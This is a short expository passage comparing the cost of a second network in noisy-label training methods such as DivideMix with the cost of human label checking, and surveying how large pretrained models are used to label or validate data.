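The money spent on the second network could instead pay people to check labels. In *SplitNet*'s timings, DivideMix took 8.7 hours on one graphics processor, so its second network accounts for roughly four. In four hours, a person who needs five seconds per picture could check about 2,900 pictures, or 6% of CIFAR-10. An hour of a person's time usually costs more than an hour on a graphics processor, so the second network is cheaper here. Checking labels could be cheaper for a model with billions of weights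 and a small dataset. However, human labels can also be wrong, as many in CIFAR-100N are.

A strong pretrained model can label examples more cheaply than people, but its labels are noisy too, so some developers combine it with two smaller networks. Bhaskar and colleagues did this for objects in road images. *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification* (2025) does it for text, training two classifiers in parallel on labels from a large language model. The method keeps every label and weights each example based on the classifiers' training history.

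A strong model can also check existing labels, as in Gou, Yang and colleagues' self-validation, which did far better than a co-taught pair. Checking takes an extra pass over the data and another round of training, so it probably uses about as much compute as a second model.
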